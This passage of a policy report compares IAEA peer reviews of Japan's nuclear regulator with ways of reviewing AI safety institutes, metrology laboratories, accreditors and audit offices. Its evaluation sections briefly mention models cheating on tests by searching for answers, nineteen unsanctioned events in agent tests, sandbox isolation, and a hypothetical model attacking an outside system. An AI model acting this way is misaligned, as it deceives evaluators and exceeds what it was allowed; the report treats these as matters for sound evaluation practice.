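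The inspection reform was the main success. When the mission ended, the IAEA (2020) announced that the NRA now had the right to inspect without notice at any time. The NRA had also set up new training courses and sent inspectors to work with the American regulator, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF, 2020). Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who led the follow-up, said the inspectors had "certainly been well trained". The team also credited the NRA with a process for regularly reviewing its rules, and noted that the government had given it more resources.

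The unfinished work was less visible to the public. The team urged the NRA to document and fully apply its management system, strengthen its oversight of radiation protection and bring its emergency arrangements into line with a newer IAEA standard. The 2016 team had asked for work in the same three areas, so at least some of the open findings are probably in them. A management system takes longer to finish than a rule because every department must write down its procedures and then follow them.

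The follow-up team also added a new recommendation on protecting workers from radiation. Japan had left the transport of radioactive material out of the 2016 review but included it in 2020, and the team made four recommendations and one suggestion about it. Japan finished the follow-up with ten open items, old and new. The 85% figure covers only the subjects that Japan had put forward for review in 2016.

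It also weights all tasks equally, so changing the law to let inspectors enter any plant counts as much as revising a guidance document. The team closed a larger share of the optional suggestions than of the recommendations, which might just mean the suggestions were easier.

Reviewers can also close a recommendation before the reform has been shown to work. The follow-up took place in January 2020, and the new inspection system did not go into full operation until April. Jammal named its effective implementation as one of the remaining challenges. The team could confirm that Japan had changed the law, trained inspectors and prepared the system, but it could not yet know whether inspectors would find more problems.

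### The findings that kept coming back

The fourth mission took place in early 2026, with 18 experts from 17 countries and five IAEA staff. According to *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年次報告の概要*, a summary of the Nuclear Regulation Authority's (NRA) annual report, the team praised the NRA's leadership and transparent decisions. It also said that the meetings where the NRA and the operators jointly review the results of their emergency drills could be a model for the world.

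A comparison of the main findings on four subjects shows that two of the criticisms had been made before. A dash means the subject was not among that mission's main points.

| Subject | 2007 | 2016 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Sufficient, but the law could be clearer | Good practice: a new independent regulator | – | Praise for leadership and transparent decisions |
| Inspectors' access | Recommendation: inspections at any time | Change the law | Achieved, including unannounced inspections | – |
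| Staff | Recommendation: a workforce plan | Attract and train competent people | Progress on training and qualifications | Adopt a personnel strategy for several years |
| Management system | Recommendation: put it into practice | Complete, document and fully apply it | Document and fully apply the new system | Improve its documentation and use |

All four teams told Japan to work on its regulator's management system. The repetition is partly understandable, because the NRA was a new organisation in 2012 and had to build its own system, but by 2026 it had been working on that system for more than 13 years. Legal reform was also slow, with nearly 13 years passing between the first recommendation on inspectors' access and the full operation of the new inspection system.

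The staffing problem also continued after the NRA replaced NISA. In 2007 the government was cutting administrative posts by 5% over five years, and officials changed jobs so often that NISA had trouble keeping expertise. In 2026 the IRRS team recommended a long-term personnel strategy and asked the government to let the NRA hire more flexibly. On 2 September, the secretariat submitted such a strategy to the commissioners. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026) cites the IRRS recommendation as one reason for the strategy. JAIF (2026) reported on 4 September that the NRA had adopted the strategy in response to the ageing of its technical staff.

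Seven months from recommendation to decision is fast, but the IRRS deserves only part of the credit because the NRA's own medium-term goals and annual plan already called for a personnel strategy. The IRRS team may have sped up the work or influenced its content.

The same difficulty applies to the team's main new criticism, that the NRA should more consistently apply a "graded approach", which means spending the most effort on whatever matters most for safety. The NRA had already reached this conclusion in its self-assessment and planned changes to how it licenses power reactors and approves decommissioning plans. It is still discussing these changes with operators.

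However, the self-assessment was part of the review. In its full account of the year, the Nuclear Regulation Authority says that work on it began in January 2025, a year before the mission, and involved every division, senior officials and finally the commissioners. In its own evaluation, the regulator credits the internal meetings and study sessions with keeping staff aware of why the mission mattered. If officials first faced up to a problem while preparing for the mission, the review had an effect before the reviewers arrived. Other problems were surely well known beforehand, and readers can rarely tell the two kinds apart from the published record.

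### What a closed finding can prove

A closed finding is decent evidence that a regulator changed its rules, staffing or procedures, because reviewers can read a new law, look at training records and interview inspectors. In Japan, the changes they found between 2016 and 2020 went beyond paperwork. Inspectors gained the ability to arrive unannounced, which lets them see things they would miss on a scheduled visit.

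It is much harder to show that the reviews will lead to fewer accidents, because severe nuclear accidents are so rare that even an excellent reform would not show up in the statistics for decades. If, for illustration, the chance of a severe accident were 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year and a reform halved it, nine reactors running for ten years would have about a 0.45% chance of such an accident instead of 0.9%. The most likely outcome in both cases is no accident, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the reform worked.

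By the time of the 2020 follow-up, Japan had restarted nine of the 54 reactors it had before the accident. With so few running, accidents would be less likely whether or not the NRA had improved. Comparing Japan's accident record before and after the reviews would therefore be misleading, even over a longer period.

Good procedures also don't guarantee that a regulator's technical judgements are right. Three weeks before the 2026 mission began, Chubu Electric Power admitted that it had improperly handled the earthquake calculations for its Hamaoka plant. These calculations set how much shaking the plant must withstand, and the company had submitted them to the NRA when it sought approval under the post-Fukushima rules. The NRA began investigating after a tip in February 2025 under Japan's scheme for reporting safety concerns. It has since stopped its review of two Hamaoka reactors because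 it no longer trusts the documents, and is considering how to improve its own review process.

An IRRS team would have had little chance of finding this, because it examines how a regulator reviews applications but doesn't redo the calculations in them. The IRRS reviews deserve some indirect credit, because the 2007 team had commended the reporting scheme and urged NISA to keep it. Still, by 2020 the NRA had closed most of the previous mission's findings, and a few years later it learned only from an informant about bad data in one of its most important reviews.

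### Did the reviews cause the reforms?

Japan's reforms may be explained by the Fukushima accident rather than the IRRS review. Any government would have been under pressure to strengthen its regulator after three meltdowns, and Japan did so four years before the IRRS team came in 2016. The accident clearly explains the regulator's independence and the rules on severe accidents.

The accident explains the changes to inspections less well, because the inspection law had hardly changed despite nearly five years of pressure. Then an IRRS team publicly criticised the law, the NRA announced its plans within days of the final report reaching the government, and the new system was ready four years later. The timing suggests that the review made a difference. However, the 2016 team noted that the NRA had identified several of the problems itself, and a new regulator busy with new safety rules might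 have turned to inspections next anyway. Even so, this is the strongest evidence in the Japanese record that the IRRS had an effect.

A comparison with the 2007 mission suggests that a review can change a regulator only when other conditions are in place. Both review teams gave much the same advice on inspections. In 2016, the regulator was independent, the public had reason to care, and the government soon asked for a follow-up, which gave the NRA a deadline for showing results. None of these conditions existed in 2007. With only two missions to compare and several differences between them, it's impossible to say which condition mattered most.

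Selection is another reason to be careful about crediting the missions, because governments that ask for one may already want to improve, in which case their regulators would have made progress anyway. The 2026 personnel strategy fits this pattern well, but NISA does not. It also invited a team, prepared thoroughly and was praised for its openness, yet Japan still ignored the recommendation on inspections, so willingness to host a review is evidently a poor guide to whether a government will act on it.

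Hosts also influence what reviewers see. Japan limited the 2007 mission to power plants. In 2016 it excluded the transport of radioactive material, medical uses, emergency planning outside the plants and current work at Fukushima Daiichi, although reviewers watched an inspection there. Other IAEA teams had already visited Fukushima several times, which was a reason to leave it out. But the five findings on transport in 2020 show how much a team can miss when the host excludes a subject.

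### Are the reviewers too lenient?

Regulators who review each other have reasons to be polite, because they meet regularly at the IAEA, need each other's cooperation, and may later host a review themselves. Lacoste's own regulator hosted the first full-scope IRRS mission in 2006, a year before he led the team to Japan. Jamet, who led the 2016 team, had given the closing remarks in Tokyo in 2007 as head of the IAEA division that organised the mission. Five of the twelve experts on the 2020 follow-up team had also taken part in 2016, so they were judging the response to their own findings. This overlap helps with continuity but keeps the group of reviewers small.

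The 2007 report looks lenient in places. The team accepted that NISA was independent even though it sat inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and made only a suggestion on severe accidents. Several of the report's 17 good practices were little more than signs of effort. One was NISA's "extremely proactive" attempt to set up a management system, on which the team said much remained to be done.

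Later teams gave less praise. The 2016 team recognised only two good practices in Japan's regulator, although it considered the regulator much better than the old one, so the reviewers must have become stricter about what they praised. The number of findings is a poor measure of severity in any case, because the scope and the standards changed between the missions.

Politeness explains only part of the failure. The 2007 team stated the inspection problem clearly and gave it the strongest label available, but Japan did nothing and no one came back to check. A follow-up mission might have fixed that, but tougher reviewers would not have. Tougher reviewers could have helped on independence and severe accidents, where the team's mild findings gave Japan little reason to change.

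Shared assumptions may be a bigger problem than politeness. The 2007 team wanted NISA and the operators to trust each other more. In 2020, after investigations had blamed collusion for the accident, Jammal again encouraged the regulator to talk more with the industry, saying that open communication "does not compromise regulatory independence". This may well be good advice for the NRA, which had emphasized its independence, and the IAEA's standards call for frank but formal relations. But most reviewers are regulators who deal with operators all the time, so they're likely to see close contact as normal. A reviewer from a parliamentary committee or an audit office might have asked in 2007 whether NISA was too close to the companies.

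Defenders of peer review can reply that even a polite report helps people inside the government who want reform. A regulator that asks for more staff or power can look self-interested, so it helps to have foreign experts make the same request. The 2007 team recommended, while the government was cutting posts, that NISA work out the minimum staff it needed and base future budget requests on that figure. The 2026 team asked the government directly to give the NRA more freedom in hiring, which the NRA cannot grant itself.

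Publication strengthens this argument. Because the IAEA had put the 2007 recommendation in writing, Shima could point out in 2016 that Japan had known about the inspection problem for almost nine years. The report did not lead to a change in the law at first, but it made the delay hard to deny when the second team came.

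## How much of the IRRS applies to a body that cannot license?

Seven of the ten core modules in an IRRS review would apply to a typical AI institute, although four of those seven would need rewriting. The other three, on authorisation, inspection and enforcement, would not apply to a body that only tests models and publishes advice. A bigger problem is that an IRRS team measures a country against written requirements that governments have already accepted, and nobody has written such requirements for AI institutes.

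### The ten modules compared

In the table, "applies if rewritten" means that the subject applies but the IAEA's questions about it do not. The EU AI Office has its own column because of its legal powers.

| Module | Most institutes | EU AI Office | What reviewers could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government | Applies if rewritten | Applies if rewritten | National policy on AI safety; who carries it out; protection of that body's judgement |
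| 2. Global safety regime | Applies | Applies | Work in the Network; sharing of methods and experience |
| 3. Regulator's responsibilities | Applies | Applies | Structure, money, staff competence, records, dealings with companies and the public |
| 4. Management system | Applies | Applies | Written procedures, and whether staff follow them |
| 5. Authorisation | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nothing, since no member approves models before release |
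| 6. Review and assessment | Applies if rewritten | Applies if rewritten | Quality of the institute's own tests; in Brussels, also its checks on companies' evidence |
| 7. Inspection | Does not apply | Applies if rewritten | In Brussels, demands for documents and for access to models |
| 8. Enforcement | Does not apply | Applies | In Brussels, the policy on corrective measures and fines |
| 9. Regulations and guides | Applies if rewritten | Applies | How the body drafts, publishes and updates its guidance |
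| 10. Emergencies | Applies if rewritten | Applies if rewritten | The body's own role after a serious incident |

The three modules that would not apply to most institutes contain only seven of the 36 requirements in GSR Part 1, but those seven cover the situations in which a nuclear regulator confronts a company. Much of the rest concerns whether an organisation is well run, which is still worth checking in bodies this young and needs little adaptation. For example, a reviewer could put most of the questions in Module 3, on matters such as staff competence and record-keeping, to a testing institute after changing a few words.

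Module 6 needs the most rewriting. In nuclear regulation the company writes a safety case, a detailed demonstration that its plant is safe, and the regulator checks whether the information in it is accurate and sufficient. An AI institute usually produces the evidence itself by testing the model. Reviewers would therefore have to ask whether the institute's own tests are sound, which is closer to checking a laboratory than a regulator. The IAEA also expects regulators to spend the most effort on the biggest risks, and that part of the module transfers easily because an institute with many new models and few testers has to make the same kind of choice.

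According to the IAEA's guidelines, Module 9 reviewers examine how the regulator develops its rules and guides, and compare the contents with IAEA standards. Reviewers could examine how an institute drafts voluntary guidance, but no international text exists to compare the contents with.

Module 10 mostly concerns the emergency plans that nuclear operators keep for their own sites. It also covers, to a limited extent, what the regulator itself would do in an emergency, and only this part applies to an AI safety institute. If a model under test attacked an outside system, for example, the institute's staff would need to know whom to call and who could stop the test.

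Module 1 requires governments to have a system for reducing "existing or unregulated" radiation risks, such as old contamination that no regulator oversaw at the time. This suits AI surprisingly well. The nearest equivalent might be a dangerous model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The requirement on decommissioning and radioactive waste has no obvious counterpart in AI.

Pre-release testing looks a little like inspection, but not enough to justify keeping Module 7 everywhere. Nuclear inspectors check whether an operator is meeting its legal obligations, and they do not need its consent. Most institutes test models that companies choose to hand over, and the companies have no legal obligations for them to check. The 2007 IRRS team in Japan objected that some of the inspectors' access rested on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator, and the institutes in London and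 Washington depend on such agreements for nearly all of their access.

### The American centre and the EU AI Office

The American centre would probably do best on Module 9. It asked the public to comment on NIST AI 800-2, its draft guide to automated testing, and in November 2026 it did the same with its draft on measuring uplift. An IRRS team looks for this sort of orderly process when it reviews a nuclear regulator's guides. The centre cannot make anyone follow its guides, but reviewers could still judge how well it writes them.

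The centre would do worse on Module 3. Reviewers would find that it had no permanent director and that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and they would ask who decides what it tests and publishes.

Independence would be the hardest subject. The IAEA expects a proper separation between regulating nuclear energy and promoting it. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the centre takes part in the Network to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will continue to advocate for American interests.

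The centre regulates nobody, so it has no regulatory decisions that promotion could corrupt. But it also assesses foreign AI systems, and a government that wants American models to win abroad has an interest in how Chinese models score. Readers of those assessments need to know that nobody pressured the testers, whether or not the testers can issue a licence.

A review team could use nine of the ten modules at the AI Office in Brussels. The office has no plants to visit, so Module 7 would cover how it requests documents and evaluates models. Under Module 8, the team would ask for a written policy on when the office corrects a company and when it fines one. The office sent its first formal requests for information only in August 2026, so a team that came soon would find few finished cases and might learn more from the office's plans.

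The AI Office also has an independence problem. It is part of the European Commission, which funds and promotes European AI as well as regulating it. Some nuclear regulators are further from ministers. Nuclear Engineering International's *Hungary's nuclear regulator praised* reports that a visiting team noted that Hungary's regulator reports directly to parliament, which allows it a high level of independence. The AI Office may well make fair decisions inside the Commission, but reviewers should ask what would happen if a commissioner wanted a case dropped.

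### Reporting a missing regulator

A review without Modules 5, 7 and 8 could not be called an IRRS mission. The IAEA reserves that name for missions that cover all ten core modules and include policy discussions. The guidelines allow limited-scope missions, but not the omission of a core module. The name also matters to the public because it implies that the reviewers looked at the whole system. A government that advertised an "IRRS-style" review of its AI institute would be implying full coverage when the review had skipped enforcement.

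The organisers could instead keep all ten modules and report the empty ones as findings about the government. This would be closer to nuclear practice, because an IRRS mission reviews a country's whole framework. The IAEA's 2024 follow-up report on the United Kingdom lists the energy ministry first among the regulatory bodies visited. Under Module 1, reviewers check whether the government has set up a regulator and made it independent. The IAEA's analysis of mission reports found recommendations on independence.

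If an IRRS team visited a country where no public body could refuse a licence, it would have to recommend that the government give a regulator the power to license, rather than mark authorisation "not applicable".

An AI team that followed this logic would tell nearly every host to create a body with legal authority over advanced models. Nine of the ten members would receive roughly the same finding, and anyone can predict it now without sending a team. People who favour regulation might still welcome it from foreign experts. In Korea the team would also have to review the science minister's powers, or it would report a gap that does not exist.

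The finding would also lack an agreed basis. Nuclear reviewers can tell a government to set up a regulator because the IAEA's members accepted that requirement beforehand. No such agreement covers AI, and the American executive order of 2026 explicitly avoids authorising mandatory licensing. A recommendation to license would therefore be the reviewers' own policy opinion. They could still usefully state only the fact: "No public body in this country can require a developer to provide a model for testing." A parliament could then decide whether that is acceptable.

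### What the Network's members have agreed

The members do agree on some things about testing. They met in San Diego in December 2025 and published eight areas of consensus in February 2026. The British AI Security Institute summarised them in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it;
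- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- match the set-up to the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results even when resources are short, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports;
- make the main findings understandable to people who are not specialists;
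- give uncertainty estimates and design tests that resemble real use;
- consider other languages and cultures, where a model's safeguards may work differently.

Few researchers would reject any of these sensible principles. The members had not settled the harder questions of what evaluators should prioritise, how much they should disclose about dangerous capabilities, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. They also disagreed on how flexible a report template should be.

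In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It covers tests graded by software, often with the help of another language model. It is meant for third-party evaluators, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes as organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses.

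The guidance follows the order in which an evaluator works. Suppose a team wants to know how well a model answers graduate-level science questions:

1. The team defines the ability precisely and writes down what the test will leave out.
2. It looks for an existing set of questions. It checks whether the best models already score so highly that the test can no longer separate them, and whether the questions may have leaked into the models' training data.
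3. It adjusts the prompts and settings until the model shows what it can do. Researchers call this capability elicitation, and a team that neglects it may badly underestimate a model.
4. It runs a small trial, then the full test, and keeps complete logs.
5. It compares a sample of the automatic grades with human ones, reports the uncertainty in the score, and reads transcripts for signs that the model cheated, for instance by searching for the answers online.

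The Network warns that teams commonly go wrong in the third step by adjusting their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The score will then be too high, because the prompts have been fitted to those questions. The Network's rule of thumb is to use two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result. With 500 questions, a team would tune on 350 to 400 and keep at least 100 unseen until the end. The right split depends on the size of the set.

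A peer reviewer could check much of this. They could ask an institute for the logs of one finished evaluation, compare the tuning questions with the final ones, and see whether anyone had validated the automatic grader. The Network has come close to writing a usable standard for this part of an institute's work in less than two years.

Much of the detail, however, is in a draft, NIST AI 800-2. The Network drew on it for three design principles: results should be comparable between models, tests should reflect real use, and costs should stay under control. The Network also refers readers to the draft for more on choosing tests, setting up models and writing code. In February NIST noted that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the American centre's efforts.

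A review based on these texts would thus measure the American centre partly against its own advice. Nuclear regulators likewise help to write the IAEA's standards. This could even help, because the US government would find it awkward to reject a standard its own experts had largely drafted. But other members might reasonably ask for a text that belongs to all of them before they let anyone judge their institutes by it.

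### What the guidance leaves out

The document covers the easier part of the institutes' work. The Network says that automated tests will probably be among the first that new evaluators run, and it limited the guidance to tests that already exist. It left out the following:

- tests of AI agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks;
- tests of safeguards, in which people attack a model to find weaknesses;
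- studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- assessments that need experts in a particular field, and "open-world" evaluations, a newer kind of test;
- how to build a new test, and how to interpret the results of any test.

The British institute recorded its nineteen unsanctioned events in agent tests, so any reviewer would give these tests high priority. The Network notes that many of its practices also apply to them, but it refers readers elsewhere for problems such as setting up the sandbox, the isolated environment that should keep an agent away from other systems. This gap may close soon. After the Seoul meeting in July, members planned to agree on further practices, with particular attention to agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*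 (2026).

The lack of guidance on interpreting results is more serious for governments. If a model answers 70% of a set of dangerous chemistry questions correctly, the guidance helps an evaluator establish that the figure is sound, but not decide whether it is alarming, which is what a minister would want to know. Two institutes could follow every step, obtain the same score and give their governments opposite advice. The Network's founders had made the common interpretation of results one of their four priorities.

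Three members have written papers on the questions left open in February. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as data on chemical or biological weapons. France's INESIA advised evaluators with limited resources to first identify which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. UK AISI presents these papers as the work of individual members, so a reviewer could cite them as good ideas but not as something all ten members had accepted.

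These texts all concern the person running a test, and none deals with the institutes as public bodies. An institute could follow all of the guidance while its government cut its budget, told it which results to publish or failed to get it access to any models to test.

In IAEA terms, the Network has written part of a Safety Guide without the Safety Requirements that should stand above it. This would limit reviewers' conclusions, because only a requirement can support a recommendation. A team working from the Network's documents could suggest that an institute keep better logs, but it could not recommend that the government fund the institute properly, even if the need was obvious. It could only raise the matter as an exchange of views.

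The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has firmer wording. As the Network notes in a footnote, the code's chapter on safety and security requires model evaluations to be demonstrably valid and reproducible. But the code is a standard for the AI Office to apply to companies that build models, so reviewers can't use it to assess the AI Office itself.

### Three sample requirements

GSR Part 1, the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (2016), is only 42 pages long. Its requirements are short sentences of the form "X shall do Y". The three below are illustrations written in the same style for AI institutes, and have no official standing.

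- *Independence (illustration).* The government shall ensure that the institute can choose its test methods and report its findings without direction from AI developers or from officials responsible for promoting the AI industry.
- *Funding (illustration).* The government shall provide the institute with staff, computing capacity and money in proportion to the number and capabilities of the models it has to test.
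- *Authority (illustration).* The government shall establish a documented basis on which the institute obtains models for testing. The institute shall publish a record of each case in which a developer refused, delayed or restricted access.

The third deliberately does not require legal powers, so an institute that works by voluntary agreement could comply, as long as it admitted when the agreement failed. The British institute's 17 days without its usual access to new American models would then appear in an official record, and reviewers could count such cases from one visit to the next. A developer might object to being named, so the record could give the length of the delay and leave out the company's name.

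The sample on funding doesn't specify how much is enough. The IAEA also refers only to "adequate resources", so its reviewers have to compare a regulator's staff with its workload. In Brussels, they would ask whether 36 people can evaluate all the models that the AI Act makes them responsible for. In Washington, they would ask whether $10 million a year is enough for the work required. Reviewers could reasonably disagree on the answers, but the comparison would give them a basis for judgment.

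Governments would probably argue most about independence. The American centre's mandate includes promotion, and the AI Office belongs to an institution that wants a strong European AI industry. Ten governments might agree only on a requirement so vague that they all already met it. Even an accepted standard can fail this way. In 2007 the IRRS team decided that Japan's regulator was "effectively independent" of the ministry it was part of. An independence requirement for AI institutes would need to include something a reviewer can verify, such as a rule that only the director may approve or withhold a test report.

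### How the IAEA has adapted its own reviews

The IAEA has changed the IRRS several times to suit new circumstances. In 2018, for example, it removed a separate module on the lessons of Fukushima because the safety standards had already incorporated them. Two other changes are more useful precedents for AI.

The twelfth module is for countries planning their first nuclear power plant. A new regulator there would compare poorly with the French or American one, so the team reviews it according to its stage of development. The IAEA's guide for newcomers lists 200 actions under 20 headings, from national policy to transport safety, and spreads them over three phases, with only 46 in the first. By the third phase, when a plant may be under construction, the country should have almost all of its rules in place, and it normally receives an ordinary full mission.

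The host chooses which phases the team reviews, but if it chooses the second phase, the team also reviews the actions of the first. Expectations rise gradually. In the second phase, for instance, a regulator should have started to develop a management system, so the team would not fault it for an unfinished one.

Something similar would suit the Network, whose members range from Kenya, which joined without an institute, to Britain, whose institute has a hundred technical staff. In a first phase, a government might have to decide what its institute is for and give it a budget. In a second, the institute might hire testers, agree on access with developers and write down its methods. A third could require repeated evaluations whose results another institute had reproduced. Kenya could then host a useful review without claiming to run the same kind of organisation as Britain.

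The nuclear phases, however, end with a regulator that can license a power plant. The Network's members have no shared endpoint, because some institutes may become regulators and others may remain laboratories permanently. The final phase would therefore have to describe a mature testing body and leave licensing out. Newcomers to nuclear power usually already have a regulator for hospital and industrial radiation sources, and the IRRS team reviews that work too. The module therefore shows how to review inexperienced regulators, but not bodies without regulatory powers.

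The other precedent is a review of the IAEA itself. The agency uses radiation in its laboratories in Austria and Monaco, and an internal regulator on its own staff oversees their safety. From 30 September to 9 October 2024, an IRRS team of ten experts from ten countries and two IAEA staff members reviewed this arrangement. World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* reports that this was the first mission to review an organisation that does not belong to a single member state. The reviewers observed inspections at a laboratory that works on insect pests.

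Carl-Magnus Larsson, who led the team, called the exercise "a replicable model for other organizations". It shows that the method can work outside national government, in a small body whose regulator and regulated laboratories have the same employer. The team adapted the standard where it had to, asking for a safety policy tailored to the IAEA's own activities instead of a national one.

The IAEA's review of its own internal regulator is weaker evidence for reviewing a body without powers, because that regulator authorises and inspects the laboratories. The IAEA also organised the review and announced the results, so Larsson's praise deserves some caution. The findings are more persuasive than the praise. According to the IAEA, the team wanted a review of whether the regulator had enough people and money, and asked the agency to consider formalising the regulator's independence. The word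 "consider" points to a suggestion, so the team apparently thought the existing arrangement met the requirement but relied too much on custom.

Only two of the IAEA's nine main findings, on authorisation procedures and an inspection plan, depended on powers that most AI institutes lack. The other seven covered policy, resources, independence, the rating of incidents, written procedures, outside checks on leadership and safety culture, and the process for producing guidance. An AI institute could receive a finding on any of these once its government had agreed to a standard for them.

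## Do reviews of laboratories, accreditors and auditors fit better?

These reviews fit better in some respects. National measurement institutes are the closest match for an AI institute, because they too produce test results that other people have to trust and do not license anyone. Their reviews also include a practical check on whether the institutes get the right answer, which an IRRS mission lacks. Audit offices are the better model for reviewing an institute's independence. The reviews of accreditation bodies would matter only if AI institutes began to approve private testing companies.

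### How measurement institutes check one another

A national measurement institute keeps its country's standards for mass, length, time and so on, and calibrates other people's instruments against them. A German factory that buys parts from Brazil needs to know that a Brazilian millimetre is the same as a German one. In 1999 the institutes therefore signed a Mutual Recognition Arrangement under the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), and agreed to accept each other's calibration certificates. It started with 38 states and two international organisations, and by 2021 it covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021). (BIPM is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which maintains the arrangement's public database.)

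Two members of the Network are already connected to this system. NIST, which houses the American centre, is the American signatory, and the metrology laboratory that belongs to France's INESIA signed for France. Both organisations have years of experience with foreign reviewers, though not for their AI work.

Each institute declares what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty. BIPM's *Overview and implementation of the CIPM MRA* (2023) describes how such a claim gets into the database. Experts from the institute's own region review the claim first, then experts from the other regions review it. BIPM publishes it once all the reviewing regions have approved it.

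Part of the evidence for a claim is the institute's quality system, meaning its written procedures and records. Reviewers judge the system against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The regional metrology organisation reviews the full system at least every five years, and may send peers to visit. Between reviews, the institute submits an annual report. Under BIPM's *Guidelines for the monitoring and reporting of the operation of quality systems*, this report must disclose anything that affects the institute's published claims, such as the departure of key staff or poor results in a comparison. If AI institutes had a similar rule, the American centre would have to tell its peers about the reported move of three senior officials to the White House if their departure weakened its testing.

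The rest of the evidence comes mainly from comparisons, in which several institutes measure the same object. The procedure in BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) runs roughly as follows:

1. A specialist committee chooses what to compare, and one institute, the pilot, takes charge.
2. The pilot writes a protocol. It fixes what the participants measure and report, but leaves each laboratory to use its own method.
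3. The object travels from laboratory to laboratory, normally for no more than 18 months. Staff sometimes have to carry it by hand.
4. Each laboratory reports its result within six weeks of finishing, with a full account of the uncertainty. The pilot leaves out any result that lacks one.
5. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic, without revealing how large the discrepancy is or in which direction it lies.
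6. The participants see all the results, with names attached, in a confidential draft. A laboratory cannot withdraw a bad result unless the fault lay elsewhere, for example in a damaged object.
7. The committee approves the report and BIPM publishes it.

When a laboratory's result contradicts one of its published claims, its regional organisation must submit a plan for fixing the problem within 90 days. If the problem remains six months after it was detected, the organisation must ask for the claim to be greyed out in the database. An IRRS host, by contrast, can leave a recommendation open for years with no consequence beyond some embarrassment.

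AI institutes should copy steps 5 and 6 almost word for word. A tester who learns that everyone else scored a model at 70% can easily keep adjusting prompts until the model scores 70%. If institutes could quietly drop embarrassing results, the published results would look far more consistent than the full set.

BIPM has better evidence that the system works than the IAEA has for the IRRS, but it is still incomplete. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) reports that the database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 capability claims by 2016. Those figures measure use rather than benefit. BIPM's *CIPM MRA Review* (2015) credits the arrangement with "a high degree of rigour", but BIPM helps to run it. The individual comparisons are more convincing because each one directly tests whether a laboratory can obtain a result that others can reproduce.

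### A comparison in numbers

In an invented example, two laboratories weigh the same one-kilogram steel weight. Laboratory A finds it 100 micrograms too heavy, with a standard uncertainty of 15 micrograms. Laboratory B finds it 140 micrograms too heavy, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms.

The results differ by 40 micrograms. If the two laboratories' errors are independent, the uncertainty of that difference is √(15² + 20²) = 25 micrograms. Doubling it gives 50 micrograms, and about 95% of differences between honest laboratories should be no larger than that. Since 40 is less than 50, the results agree.

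Now suppose B reports the same weight but claims an uncertainty of only 5 micrograms. The combined uncertainty falls to about 16 micrograms, and the 40-microgram difference is more than twice that (32), so at least one laboratory has probably overstated its precision. A laboratory can therefore fail by being overconfident, even if its measurement is no worse than before. It could protect itself by claiming a huge uncertainty, but its customers would then see in the database that it cannot measure very precisely.

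With more participants, the pilot normally combines their results into a reference value and calculates how far each laboratory's result is from it. In exceptional cases the committee may decide that a reference value makes no technical sense, and BIPM then has the laboratories compared in pairs, as in this example. AI institutes would probably need that exception more often than metrologists do.

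### Accreditation bodies

Accreditation adds another layer of checking. A company that tests toys for lead wants its customers to trust the results, so it asks an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, to assess its competence. Foreign accreditation bodies then assess UKAS.

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran these peer evaluations until the end of 2025. A single body with one recognition arrangement replaced them on 1 January 2026, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). The evaluations still use ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditation bodies, and six regional groups continue to support them. A peer team examines an accreditation body's procedures and watches its assessors at work, much as IRRS reviewers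 accompany a regulator's inspectors. The other members then decide whether the body may join or stay in the arrangement.

Members can suspend or expel a body that fails, which is a serious threat because its clients pay for acceptance abroad. UKAS describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". IAF credits peer evaluation with building confidence, but its announcement gives no figures on how often evaluators catch a poor accreditor.

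An AI institute tests models itself, so in this system it would correspond to the toy-testing company, not to UKAS. It could apply to its national accreditation body for an ordinary assessment under ISO/IEC 17025 without waiting for a new international scheme. The assessors would check its records, its staff's competence and how it handles complaints. They might know very little about how to get the best performance out of a language model, and would need outside experts for that.

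Peer evaluation of accreditors would become relevant if the institutes started to approve private AI evaluators. That is plausible, since the Network wrote its first best practice document for such companies. But an institute should probably have its own testing examined before it judges anyone else's.

### Audit offices

A supreme audit institution is a country's national audit office, such as the Government Accountability Office in the United States. It checks how the government spends money and publishes what it finds. Some audit offices are courts and can impose penalties, but most can only report, and they depend on parliament and the public to believe them.

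Reviews between national audit offices follow the *Peer Review Guidelines* (2019) of INTOSAI, their international organisation. The office that wants a review decides on its purpose, its scope and the standards the reviewers will apply, usually those of the auditing profession. INTOSAI suggests a self-assessment first but doesn't require one. The office approaches one or more audit offices abroad, sometimes two years ahead, and signs a memorandum with them on access to documents, confidentiality, costs and publication. The reviewers then read files, interview people, discuss their findings with the host office and write a report.

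The host is free to ignore the report. Reviews themselves are voluntary in most countries, although the American and Indonesian offices are required by law or otherwise to undergo them. INTOSAI lists several benefits that an office can hope for, including better methods and more credibility, but the list does not record what reviews have changed.

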